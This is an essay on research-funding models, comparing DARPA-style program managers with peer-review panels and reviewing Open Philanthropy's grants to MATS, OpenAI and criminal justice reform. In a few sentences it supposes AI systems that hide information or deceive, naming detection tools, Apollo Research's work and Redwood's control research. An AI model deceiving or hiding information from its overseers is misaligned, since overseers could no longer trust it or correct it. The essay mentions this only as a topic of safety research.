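DARPA's own list of achievements leaves out the programs that failed. Ben Reinhardt, who studied the agency because he wanted to build a private version of it, estimated in *Why does DARPA work?* (2020) that only 5 to 10% of its programs succeed. The failures he mentions include jetpacks and an attempt to create nuclear fusion with sound waves. His estimate fits the agency's own attitude (Hepburn joked that if you don't invent the internet, you get a B), though it depends heavily on what counts as a success.

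At that success rate, 250 programs would produce between 12 and 25 successes. But a manager who runs three independent programs has only a 14 to 27% chance of at least one success, so roughly three quarters or more of such managers would leave without one. DARPA can tolerate this because it has about 100 managers at a time and constantly brings in new ones. Its history supports paying many people to pursue separate ideas. It is much weaker support for relying on one or two program officers, who may be among the majority whose ideas don't work.

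Reinhardt gives most of the credit to the program managers, but DARPA has other advantages that could explain part of its success. Congress has given it unusual freedom in hiring and contracting. Its funding has also been steady. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* puts it at $3.59 billion in 1996 and $3.50 billion in 2021, adjusted for inflation. And the world's best-funded military can buy what the agency develops. There is no way to test how DARPA would have done over the past 60 years with the same money and the same customer but with peer-review panels in place of program managers.

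In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) identify the model's main features as a flexible organisation and program directors with the authority to design programs, choose projects and manage them actively. They expect it to suit research with a clear mission, on early-stage technologies, in areas where the existing system of companies and funders works badly. Technologies at this stage still improve slowly for each dollar spent but may soon improve much faster.

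AI safety meets two of these conditions fairly well. The field is young, and companies have too little incentive to pay for it. Its mission is clear only in broad terms, because researchers disagree about what a safe advanced AI system would look like and which dangers matter most. The paper is mainly an argument about where the model fits, so it doesn't establish how well the model works there. Goldstein and Kearney are two of its four authors, so the leading studies of ARPA agencies are less independent of one another than they may appear.

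The agencies that copied DARPA are a better test because we can study them without already knowing that they succeeded. Goldstein et al. (2020) compared 25 clean-energy startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and other similar companies. The funded startups produced more patents than any of the comparison groups. They also did better commercially than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than other clean-energy startups. ARPA-E's choices and support therefore seem to have helped with invention, but the evidence of a commercial advantage is weak. The sample is small, and the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from good selection and how much from ARPA-E's money and management.

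In their review of ARPA-E, the National Academies considered capable leadership, empowered program directors and active management important, but found that these features do not guarantee success and that an agency without them would not necessarily fail. A second review, with funding from ARPA-E, is under way and will examine what the agency's programs have achieved. In later work, Goldstein and Kearney compared program directors' choices with outside reviewers' scores.

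### Two AI programs built around one person's idea

In 2016 David Gunning, a DARPA program manager, launched the Explainable AI program. He observed that the most accurate machine-learning systems were often the hardest to understand. A soldier or intelligence analyst given a recommendation by one had no good way to tell when to trust it. Gunning wanted systems that could explain their decisions without losing much accuracy.

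DARPA paid eleven teams to build such systems and another to study the psychology of explanation. Some teams modified neural networks to make their internal workings easier to interpret, some used simpler models, and others built a second model to explain the first. The teams then tested the explanations on people, which many researchers in the field had not been doing.

Gunning left before the program ended in 2021, and Matt Turek took over. In a retrospective with Eric Vorm and Jennifer Wang, they report that users preferred systems that gave explanations, but that the explanations didn't always help them do a task better. Explanations were more useful when the task was hard or the AI was wrong, and could get in the way when reading them took too much effort. The teams found no single method that worked for every user and every task. They also released a collection of software tools for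 other researchers.

This result is useful, though more modest than the program's original aim. It is also hard to say how much of the field's growth DARPA caused. LIME, one of the best-known methods for explaining a model's predictions, appeared in early 2016, before the program began. But Gunning clearly got a dozen teams to work on the same question at the same time, with real users in their experiments.

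The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which began work in 2023 and borrows heavily from DARPA, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a program built around an idea from David Dalrymple, one of its first program directors. In his thesis for the program, published in early 2024, Dalrymple proposed that researchers write a mathematical model of the part of the world that an AI system would affect, along with a precise description of which outcomes are unsafe. A second AI system, the "gatekeeper", would let the first one act only after checking a proof that the risk would stay below an agreed limit.

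Under the plan, some teams would develop the mathematics and software, others would train AI to use them, and others would try the approach on practical problems such as running an electricity grid. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, joined as scientific director in August 2024.

It's unclear whether anyone can model the world accurately enough for this approach to work. Engineers already have good equations for a power grid, so a proof that an AI controller keeps it stable could be strong evidence that the real grid will stay stable. Nobody has comparable equations for how a chatbot conversation might affect the user.

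Both programs show that one person with a thesis and tens of millions of dollars can organise many research groups. Gunning's teams could use any method that might make AI easier to understand, so one method could fail without damaging the rest. Dalrymple's program depended more on its thesis being right, because its three groups of teams were parts of one design. If nobody could build adequate world models, much of the work would lose its main purpose at once. Adding more teams wouldn't solve this problem, because they would share the same premise, as in the earlier portfolio example.

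### How a foundation's program officer differs

Philanthropic funders have copied DARPA's idea of a knowledgeable person who looks for gaps in a field and recruits people to fill them, but they have mostly left out the limits that DARPA places on that person.

| | DARPA program manager | Philanthropic program officer |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the job | Usually less than five years | No fixed end |
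| Weak projects | The agency can end a contract partway through | The funder mostly waits and declines to renew |
| Goals | Technical targets with milestones | Often a broad research direction or support for an organisation |
| Who needs the result | A military service or a company, in most cases | Often nobody in particular |
| Public oversight | Congress and the Pentagon | Mainly the foundation's own board |

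If a DARPA program manager dislikes a researcher's work, the researcher can expect a different manager within a few years. Foundation program officers have no set departure date, so a researcher who depends on one can only hope that the officer leaves or changes her mind.

Milestones are easier to copy. A grantmaker can already make the second half of a grant conditional on progress, and this should work for projects with a measurable aim, such as a tool that detects when an AI system is hiding information. It would work badly for open-ended research, where people who have to meet a target may choose questions they already know how to answer. A small nonprofit may also have to lay off staff if a payment stops, while a large defence contractor can move its staff to another project.

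The people who will use the technology also correct DARPA managers. Jeff Rogers, a program manager, wanted soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan to wear sensors that measured the pressure from explosions. When he described his design to special forces troops at Fort Bragg, they told him they would never wear it. He asked what they would wear and changed the design, and US forces were soon using 10,000 of the new sensors.

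An AI safety researcher usually has no equivalent of those soldiers. The most likely users are AI companies, which can ignore a useful method if it is expensive or slows down a product. A program officer could ask engineers at several companies what they would use before funding a new monitoring tool. This would take little effort, but it would be a poor way to choose research on problems the companies don't think they have, and some of the most important safety work may be on those problems.

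Congress approves DARPA's budget and can publicly question the officials responsible for the agency. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told senators that the department had put DARPA and several other innovation offices under him, partly to reduce duplication. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz are unelected, and Congress does not oversee Coefficient Giving's decisions to turn down research agendas.

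But public oversight can also weaken the features that made DARPA worth copying. Michael inherited a list of 14 critical technology areas for the department and cut it to six. A shorter list may help the military concentrate its money, but it could also leave a program manager less room to pursue a subject that nobody above him has thought of. Some duplication also helps a hits-based funder, since a second office might back a project that the first one rejected. Oversight also takes staff time. The UK government exempted ARIA from freedom of information requests to spare a small agency the administrative work, but the exemption makes it harder for outsiders to find out what its program directors got wrong.

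## Do individual judges choose better research than panels?

ARPA-E, the US energy agency modelled on DARPA, lets its program directors choose projects but also asks outside experts to score every full proposal. Researchers can therefore see how often the directors went against the experts and how the resulting projects turned out. Most studies look at either individual discretion or peer-review panels, in which several experts score each proposal and the funder mostly follows the combined scores. Few compare the two on the same proposals.

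### Better at what?

Suppose a panel funds ten projects that each do 10 units of good. A program officer with the same budget funds nine that do 2 units each and one that does 100. Her typical project does a fifth as much good as the panel's, but her total is 118 units against 100. If her one big success had turned out like the others, her total would have been 20. Distinguishing good judgment from luck in a record like hers takes a very large number of projects.

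Funders may also want new ideas or a fair process. Researchers often study novelty because they can measure it early, but a new idea can still be wrong. Fairness matters most to public agencies. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, note that programs that pass over the highest-scoring proposals can face complaints about fairness and transparency. A private foundation can tolerate these complaints, but it may lose good applicants if they think only the program officer's friends get money.

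### The proposals that nobody funds

To find out whether individuals or panels choose better, you would ideally fund every proposal and see which ones succeed. In practice, the data leave out rejected proposals. For example, *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* covers only the 227 funded applications out of 2,063 submitted to the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Following the other 1,836 applicants wouldn't fully solve the problem, since a project may fail only because nobody funded it.

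Researchers have found partial ways around this. They can compare the results of funded projects that scored well with those of funded projects that scored worse. All of these projects got money, so the grant can't explain the difference in results, but the comparison reveals little about the proposals the panel rejected. Researchers can also assign reviewers to proposals at random, which shows what makes reviewers harsh but not whether their harshness was justified.

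### Do panels' scores predict anything?

Goldstein and Kearney cite Li and Agha's 2015 analysis of 137,215 NIH research grants from 1980 to 2008 as evidence that peer review has some value. An NIH panel's scores put each proposal on a scale from 0 (best) to 100, and the agency generally funds proposals in that order until the money runs out. Li and Agha compared grants from the same year and subject whose applicants had similar publications, past grants and institutions. Without this comparison, a panel could seem good at judging proposals when it was only funding well-known applicants.

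| Result of the grant | Fall when the score was one standard deviation (about 10 points) worse |
|---|---|
| Publications | 7% |
| Citations | 15% |
| Publications among the most-cited 5% | 16% |
| Publications among the most-cited 1% | 19% |
| Publications among the most-cited 0.1% | 22% |
| Patents | 14% |

These figures weaken Karnofsky's case against committees. Panel scores predicted exceptional papers better than ordinary ones. If panels settled on safe compromises, we would expect the opposite. Most of this predictive ability was at the very top of the scale, where grants with nearly perfect scores produced about twice the average number of papers in the most-cited 0.1%. The difference between grants scoring 20 and 30 was negligible. Panels may still have rejected some extraordinary ideas, but the figures make it less likely that they did so systematically.

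The scores are still a very poor guide to any particular grant. The median grant led to 116 citations and the average to 291, with a standard deviation of 574. Grants scored 10 points worse got about 43 fewer citations on average, which is small compared with that spread. If citations follow a log-normal distribution with this median and average, the better-scored of two grants 10 points apart would get more citations only about 53% of the time.

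Fang and colleagues later reanalysed many of the same grants (102,740, according to Lab Manager). Among proposals that had scored well enough to have a realistic chance of funding, they found that the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in how productive the grants were. This result and the earlier one can both be true. An agency that makes thousands of grants gains a lot from a slight advantage on each one, but a foundation choosing between two strong proposals gains almost nothing from knowing which of them a panel scored slightly higher.

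### When reviewers disagree

The scores predict so little partly because reviewers often disagree. Statisticians measure agreement on a scale where 1 means all reviewers give a proposal the same rating and 0 means their ratings don't distinguish between proposals at all. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites figures of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programs at the NSF and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. In 2018, Pier and colleagues had reviewers assess the same NIH applications and also found very poor agreement.

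Reviewers agree much more often about bad proposals than about good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved funding in 81 to 82% of cases when the application was weak, but in only 33 to 35% when it was among the best. Part of this gap arose because the "fundable" range was narrow, so a small difference in scores could push an application out of it. Pairs with greater expertise agreed no more often than the others.

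Reviewer disagreement isn't a problem for every funder. According to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, experts who assessed applications for these European Union research grants agreed closely even before they met to discuss them, perhaps partly because the proposals were generally of high quality. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of disagreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They tested factors including the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, and most of the effects they found were small. For instance, reviewers of the same gender disagreed slightly less. So a funder probably can't eliminate most disagreement by choosing a different mix of reviewers.

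The disagreement among reviewers that people often cite against panels is an equally good argument against relying on one person, because replacing a panel with one of its members makes the decision depend even more on who that member is. If the agreement figure for a single reviewer is *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). When *r* is 0.3, that is 0.56 for three reviewers and 0.81 for ten. With ten, a second group of similar reviewers would probably produce much the same ranking, though all of them could still be wrong in the same way.

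*Registered report protocol*, the plan for the Norwegian study, notes that disagreement among reviewers isn't always a problem, because none of them knows a whole field and they notice different things. Individual judgment has an advantage when someone can tell useful disagreement from noise.

### The penalty for new ideas

The best evidence that panels are conservative comes from an experiment reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Random assignment kept reviewers from choosing proposals they expected to like.

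An earlier paper on the experiment, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), reports that a proposal one standard deviation more novel than another ranked 4.5 percentile points lower. A drop of that size usually wouldn't change a funding decision, but it can for proposals near the cutoff. If a funder accepts the top 10%, a proposal that would have ranked in the 92nd percentile falls to between the 87th and 88th and is not funded.

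The evaluators in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment seem to have marked down novel proposals because they had trouble judging ideas far from what they knew. This supports Karnofsky's view that unusual ideas are hard to explain to a group. The researchers found little sign that evaluators were marking down rivals for strategic reasons, and doubts about feasibility explained only a minority of the penalty. The experiment doesn't show that the evaluators were wrong, since it measured their opinions of the proposals and not what the projects achieved.

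*Evaluating New Ideas* (Foss 2014) also reports that evaluators in the experiment were harsher on proposals close to their own field, which complicates the case for experts. A program officer who knows one subject deeply might therefore be too hard on it and too generous to subjects she knows less well. If all her proposals come from the same subject, her harshness affects them equally and doesn't change how she ranks them. It could matter more if she has to divide a budget between, say, technical AI safety and AI policy.

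A funder can reduce the penalty for novelty without letting one person decide. In an experiment, active biomedical researchers choosing which projects to fund tended to prefer those that had divided reviewers. Funding agencies usually just average the reviewers' scores. At least some of the conservatism of panels may therefore come from how funders combine opinions rather than from what individual scientists want to fund.

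Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* suggests several other ways to combine individual judgment with panel review. Each reviewer could have a "golden ticket" that guarantees funding for one application whatever the others think. At least two private foundations in Europe are trying this. An agency could also set aside money for projects that receive both very high and very low scores. Both ideas resemble the champion rule that some venture capital firms use.

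### Program directors who overruled the reviewers

ARPA-E's program directors could already act on this kind of disagreement. Goldstein and Kearney obtained the review scores of 1,216 proposals to the agency from 2009 to 2015. Each proposal had about three reviews, and ARPA-E accepted 31% of the proposals. The program director read the reviews and the applicants' replies, then recommended which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agreed.

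Goldstein and Kearney worked out which proposals would have won in each program if ARPA-E had chosen those with the highest average reviewer scores. Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% would not have been funded. If the directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been closer to 69%. The directors therefore agreed with the reviewers to some extent, but they often departed from the score rankings.

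Among proposals with the same average score, the directors were more likely to choose those that had divided the reviewers. A high score from one reviewer helped a proposal, and a low score from another did it little harm. The directors also favored proposals that reviewers called "creative", a word used in only 2% of reviews. If one reviewer out of three used it, the chance of funding was about 13 percentage points higher than for other proposals with the same average score. Some directors said they ignored the scores and read the comments.

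Whatever her taste, a director can also choose a more varied set of projects, because she sees all the proposals to her program, while the typical reviewer in these data read six. One ARPA-E program on batteries for electric cars funded new materials, new manufacturing processes and designs that didn't use lithium. Reviewers who score proposals separately might give their highest marks to several versions of the same idea.

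By early 2016, the projects that directors had chosen despite low average scores were doing about as well as the others in publications, patent applications and commercial progress. This is the most encouraging evidence for individual discretion, but the estimates are very imprecise. After adjusting for factors such as grant size, Goldstein and Kearney found that the low-scoring projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to lead to a publication. The margin of error runs from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely, so they could have missed a fairly large disadvantage. Projects that at least one reviewer had strongly disliked were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, but that was one of two notable differences in 15 comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

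The study is also far too small to detect hits. If 3% of the high-scoring projects and 6% of the low-scoring ones became great successes, the groups would have about two and five great successes respectively. Nobody could distinguish that difference from luck, even though the directors would have doubled the rate of great successes. Nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected would have performed, either. They might have done better than the projects that replaced them, in which case the directors' discretion led to worse results.

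Goldstein and Kearney were testing whether it helps to let a well-informed person depart from a panel's opinions. The directors had those opinions when they decided, so the results don't compare a judge with a panel, and they offer little support for a program officer who consults nobody.

### Small grants without a panel

The NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research program, which began in 1990, offers a longer record of staff deciding without outside reviewers. Researchers usually talked to a program director before sending in a proposal of a few pages. In 2005, 76% of these proposals were funded, over three times the rate for proposals that went to reviewers.

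*Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) assessed the program's 16 years, during which NSF staff made 4,972 grants worth $284 million. One grant supported early work on reading DNA by passing it through a tiny hole in a membrane. Nobody had yet proposed this method in a journal, but the program director recognised that it could make sequencing far cheaper. Another grant helped a biologist study whether genes affect how honeybees behave, when few people thought honeybees were suitable for genetic research.

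Wagner and Alexander linked more than 10% of the grants to transformative results. They considered this too high and concluded that the staff had been too cautious, because the National Academies had suggested that around 3% of high-risk projects should succeed on this scale. Federation of American Scientists material on science policy cites the 10% figure and describes the program as "wildly effective".

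I find the figure is hard to believe.

Wagner and Alexander describe success at this level as helping to create whole new fields of inquiry, which would mean that roughly 500 small grants did so. They relied heavily on what grantees and program directors reported about their own projects, although they checked selected cases against citations. They also had no control group, so the same researchers might have done equally well with ordinary grants.

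Their finding that staff rarely used the program is more solid. NSF allowed its staff to spend up to 5% of their funds this way, but a 2001 review found that they were spending about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander suspect that the agency didn't reward staff for taking risks. If so, giving people discretion achieves little when a failed grant could end their careers.

The program's grantee survey also suggests that some ideas never reach a panel. A quarter of the surveyed grantees said an extremely important reason for applying to the program was that they expected panel reviewers to find their idea too risky, too new, too controversial or too contrary to accepted views. They may have been wrong, but a researcher who expects rejection might not write a proposal at all.

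Evidence from the NIH is mixed. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's data had scores worse than 50, so staff had almost certainly made an exception for them. These grants led to more citations than their scores would predict. But Ginther and Heggeness found that in NIH fellowships for young scientists, reviewers' recommendations predicted later success better than staff discretion did. One possible explanation is that people who can make only a few exceptions save them for the cases they feel surest about, and that their judgment looks worse when they make more. ARPA-E's directors overruled the scores about half the time without an obvious loss, but they were specialists choosing projects for programs they had designed themselves.

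### Backing people for longer

The best-known evidence for people-based giving, the approach Karnofsky prefers, comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that supports biomedical scientists rather than particular projects. In 2011, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso reported that its investigators produced more highly cited work than similar scientists with NIH grants.

This supports funding people, but it isn't evidence for letting one person choose them, because the institute uses reviewers to select its investigators. It also supports them for longer than a typical NIH grant does, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. Scientists with several secure years can try work that may fail, which they would have good reason to avoid if they needed results for a renewal application. Scientists chosen by NIH panels might do just as well if they had the same security.

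The comparison also depends on finding NIH scientists similar to the institute's investigators. Nintil, a blog that reviews research on science funding, notes that being a woman seemed about four times as predictive of selection by the institute as publishing a lot. The reviewers may have noticed talented women whom other funders had undervalued, or they may have been biased. Either way, they were choosing on more than publication records, so the investigators may have differed from the comparison group in unmeasured ways.

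A foundation could therefore adopt the long grants without changing how it chooses people. A program officer who picks a brilliant researcher but gives her one year of funding, with milestones every three months, has left out the long grant, which is the part to copy.

### How much of this applies to AI safety?

ARPA-E's battery program had a target of $250 per kilowatt-hour, and anyone could check whether a project had moved towards it. AI safety has few targets like this. Researchers can count papers and citations, but in a small field the citations come largely from people who agree about what is promising. If a program officer funds many researchers who favour one approach, they will cite each other, and her choices will look better than they are.

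Experts in AI safety also disagree about which research approaches can work, not just about the quality of a proposal. Imagine a plan to read a model's goals from its internal workings. One reviewer gives it a 9 because she thinks it is the only reliable way to catch a deceptive system. Another gives it a 2 because he expects the method to fail on more capable models. The average of 5.5 doesn't represent either reviewer's view, and more reviews would mainly show how many people are on each side. A panel that averages such scores will favour projects nobody objects to, while a single program officer will favour projects that fit her own view of what works.

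ARPA-E's practice suits this situation better than either of those. A grantmaker could ask for reviews from people who disagree with her about AI, fund some projects that only one of them loves, and check that her whole portfolio doesn't depend on a single view. This only works if she takes the projects those reviewers favour seriously, and the ARPA-E data don't show how directors behaved when they thought a reviewer had misunderstood the whole problem.

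The finding that reviewers mostly agree about weak proposals probably applies more easily to AI safety. People with very different views about AI can all recognise a budget that makes no sense or an experiment that can't answer the research question. Two or three people could quickly screen out many of these proposals before a program officer chooses among the rest.

Goldstein and Kearney could study ARPA-E only because the agency had kept the scores of every proposal, including those its directors rejected. An AI safety funder could do the same with little effort by having two grantmakers write down separate scores before they discuss a proposal. It would also need to track the applicants it turned down, some of whom will have found money elsewhere.

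## What have hits-based grants in AI safety achieved?

A fair record of a funder's AI safety grants would list every grant, what came of it, what staff predicted beforehand, and what would probably have happened without the money. The last is hard to establish even in fields with clear results. *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis, 2018) gives an example from Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Over 200 American companies had promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, after campaigns funded mainly by $3 million in Open Philanthropy grants. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the pledges would affect about 225 million hens. But some companies had pledged before the grants, and Davis thought much or all of the later success might have been inevitable by then.

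Open Philanthropy originally expected to publish an in-depth review of each grant. By 2018 it had dropped this plan, because most of its grants were long shots and a funder learns very little when a long shot fails. Staff instead spoke to grantees about every six months and published what they learned when it seemed especially informative. According to Davis, grantees in advocacy and field-building had rarely been clear successes or failures.

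Davis is right that the failure of one grant with a 50% chance of working shouldn't change anyone's mind. But suppose a program officer estimates that 20 independent grants each have a 50% chance of working, and only four work. If her estimates were right, four or fewer successes would happen 0.6% of the time. A funder can notice this only if somebody has recorded how each grant turned out.

### The small grant that became MATS

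Berger says MATS received its first grant, $250,000, in 2019, when it was a student side project, but the funders' grant pages suggest a later start. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* (2021) lists $210,000 in May 2021 for stipends at the Stanford group's summer research fellowship, and the earliest support it mentions is from January 2020. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for a two-month program already called MATS, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, which also lists about $1 million for the second cohort. The third cohort got another $2 million in November 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* (2022). Berger may have had a different grant in mind or got the year wrong.

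Open Philanthropy recommended over $3.2 million for the three cohorts alone, so the large training program cost far more than $250,000. The small early grants were valuable mainly because they let Open Philanthropy see whether the students could run a program before it committed larger sums.

Nearly every figure about the results comes from MATS itself. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows over four years and more than 150 papers. It also reports that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded startups in the field. An earlier notice, *Apply to MATS 9.0*, gave the 80% figure only for alumni who graduated before 2025.

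A 2025 survey of MATS alumni drew 123 responses, but *Where do MATS alumni go?* cautions that these came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni. Some people worry that training programs lead participants into work on AI capabilities. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni said they were doing such work. Two of them described jobs at Anthropic in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, though one combined this with alignment work.

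The bigger problem is that people who apply to an AI safety program already want to work in AI safety, and MATS picks the best 4 to 7% of them, so many fellows would have entered the field without it. If 60% of the 446 fellows would have joined anyway, MATS added 20 percentage points, or about 89 people. If 75% would have, it added about 22 people. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, and neither accounts for fellows who would have joined anyway but a year later or with worse training.

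The startup Apollo Research could matter more than all of this. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo and went through MATS, says Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS. MATS uses his statement in its advertising and he is now one of its mentors, but he knows better than anyone how Apollo began. If he is right, and Apollo's work on deceptive AI systems turns out to be important, that alone could justify the early grants.

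MATS could get a much better estimate of its effect on careers by comparing the careers of applicants who only just got in with those of applicants who only just missed. The two groups should be about equally capable, so a large difference between them would be good evidence that the program changes careers.

### The other successes on the list

Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published in October shortly before the organisation changed its name, gives a longer list of successes. One is Cybench, a set of tests by Percy Liang at Stanford that measures how well an AI model can carry out cyberattacks. Evaluators now use it to check new models before release. Another is Epoch AI, which publishes data on how fast AI is improving and has been cited by the UK government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Redwood Research, also on the list, pioneered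 work on control, which institutions such as the UK AI Security Institute have since taken up.

The list is a pitch to other donors, so it would not include failures. Still, these examples are better evidence than a funder's own opinion, because people with no obligation to the funder chose to use the work. They show that the work was useful to somebody, but not that it reduced risk, since a company can release a model even after a test reveals that it is dangerous.

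The list also counts some of the same success twice. It includes both MATS, a training program, and Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove that AI-written code is correct, but MATS lists Theorem among the companies its alumni co-founded. The two shouldn't both get full credit for the same work.

In the same document, Open Philanthropy admits to one large mistake, which was being slow to act on its view that more capable AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile. It was glad that a smaller funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been making its own grants in the meantime. A list of past grants can't reveal this kind of mistake because it leaves out the grants that nobody made.

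Berger and Oehlsen explain in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that there were few obvious ways to help in the early years, so Open Philanthropy gave people a lot of freedom and funded many who disagreed with each other, as it still does. Two groups it had funded produced papers pointing in opposite directions on whether AI models help people make biological weapons. This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, but it also makes the portfolio hard to judge, because some grantee will look right whatever happens. To know whether the funder chose well, you would have to compare how much it gave to each side.

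### $30 million for OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The same amount would have paid for 120 grants of $250,000.

OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, according to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017). Open Philanthropy instead proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

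Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its relationship with OpenAI, and only a little from the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that might build extremely powerful AI, so it could encourage safety research there and learn how the field worked. OpenAI had initially emphasised distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous. Open Philanthropy considered their different starting assumptions a reason to work together.

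Open Philanthropy's argument for such a large grant was hits-based. It reasoned that OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and it was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

The grant page also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisers when it concluded that OpenAI and DeepMind were the labs that best fitted its aims. Some of that advice may therefore have come from OpenAI's own staff.

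Criticism began within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else from the deal, which he thought was public support for its claim to be an AI safety organisation. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

Later critics worry more about what OpenAI became. Its nonprofit is now a foundation whose 26% stake in the OpenAI business makes up much of its roughly $130 billion valuation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would be extraordinarily important. But if OpenAI has made AI more dangerous by speeding up the race to build it, the grant was worse than a waste of money. In May 2026, a reader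 of Coefficient Giving's hiring notice called the grant "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asked for public reflection on what had gone wrong.

Karnofsky has defended the grant by saying that the board seat let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early stage. In the comments on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, another defender argued that young organisations normally offer seats to their major backers, so OpenAI had not given up much. A commenter also pointed out that it is hard to establish what any one board member changed. This was a large part of why it was difficult to answer a sceptic who asked whether Open Philanthropy could share any clear wins.

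If OpenAI could easily have raised the $30 million elsewhere, the money probably didn't speed it up much. That leaves the endorsement Hoffman described as the main possible harm, and whatever Karnofsky achieved on the board as the main possible benefit. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask at the end of the grant whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, which is the right question. A detailed public answer would be more useful than another argument about whether OpenAI has been good for the world. Without one, I wouldn't count the grant as a hit, though it's also hard to show that it did much damage.

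### Criminal justice, where somebody could do the sums

Open Philanthropy's criminal justice program is easier to judge. Open Philanthropy hired Chloe Cockburn to lead the program in 2015 and described the expansion as substantially a "bet on Chloe". In November 2021 it turned the program into a separate organisation, Just Impact, with about $50 million in initial funding. *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* (Robinson and Berger, 2021) explained that the best global health charities could do more good with the same money.

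They put the program's grants before the split at over $130 million. Sempere (2022), in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, counted almost $200 million from 2013 to 2021, including the money for Just Impact. He then estimated the cost of one extra year of healthy life through prison reform, through the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and through GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people.

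| Use of the money | Expected cost per healthy year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reform of the whole US prison system | $8,160 | $1,300 to $290,000 |
| Closing the Rikers Island jail | $837 | $200 to $19,000 |
| GiveDirectly | $690 | $160 to $2,700 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | $245 | $90 to $800 |

Sempere at first reported $76,000 for systemic reform, over nine times the figure in the table. Readers pointed out that he had averaged the cost per healthy year across possible outcomes, when he should have divided the cost by the average number of healthy years. Suppose a $1,000 grant is equally likely to produce one healthy year or 100. The cost per year is either $1,000 or $10, and the average of those is $505. But a donor who makes many such grants gets an average of 50.5 years for each $1,000, or about $20 per year. Averaging the costs per year makes long shots look far worse than they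 are, so evaluators of hits-based funders have to avoid it.

The corrected estimate still depends on guesses, such as a 1 to 10% chance that $2 billion to $20 billion would transform the prison system. Sempere also left out crimes by released prisoners and the money governments save on prisons, though he included both in a rough version in an appendix. He considered his unfamiliarity with the research one of his main weaknesses. But the overall conclusion doesn't depend on his model, because Cockburn said in 2020 that Open Philanthropy's estimates made the program about a quarter as valuable per dollar as GiveWell's top charities, although she thought the true figure was higher.

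He also complained that Open Philanthropy had given $100 million of the total after acknowledging in 2019 that these charities were hard to beat. Open Philanthropy replied that grants only appeared to surge that year because it records the full amount of a multi-year grant when it makes the grant. The program's budget had stayed at about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021. This explains the surge, but two and a half more years at $25 million, plus $50 million for Just Impact, still come to over $110 million.

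Open Philanthropy's better defence was that a funder that leaves abruptly will find it harder to recruit program officers and persuade grantees to start ambitious projects. When it started the program, it had no experience telling people how long a program would last. When it later launched programs on South Asian air quality and global aid policy, it said it expected to work on them for at least five years. It also said that working with Cockburn had taught it a lot about funding policy work. And Just Impact did attract other donors, five of whom committed $39 million at the start, according to *With More Donors on Board* (2021).

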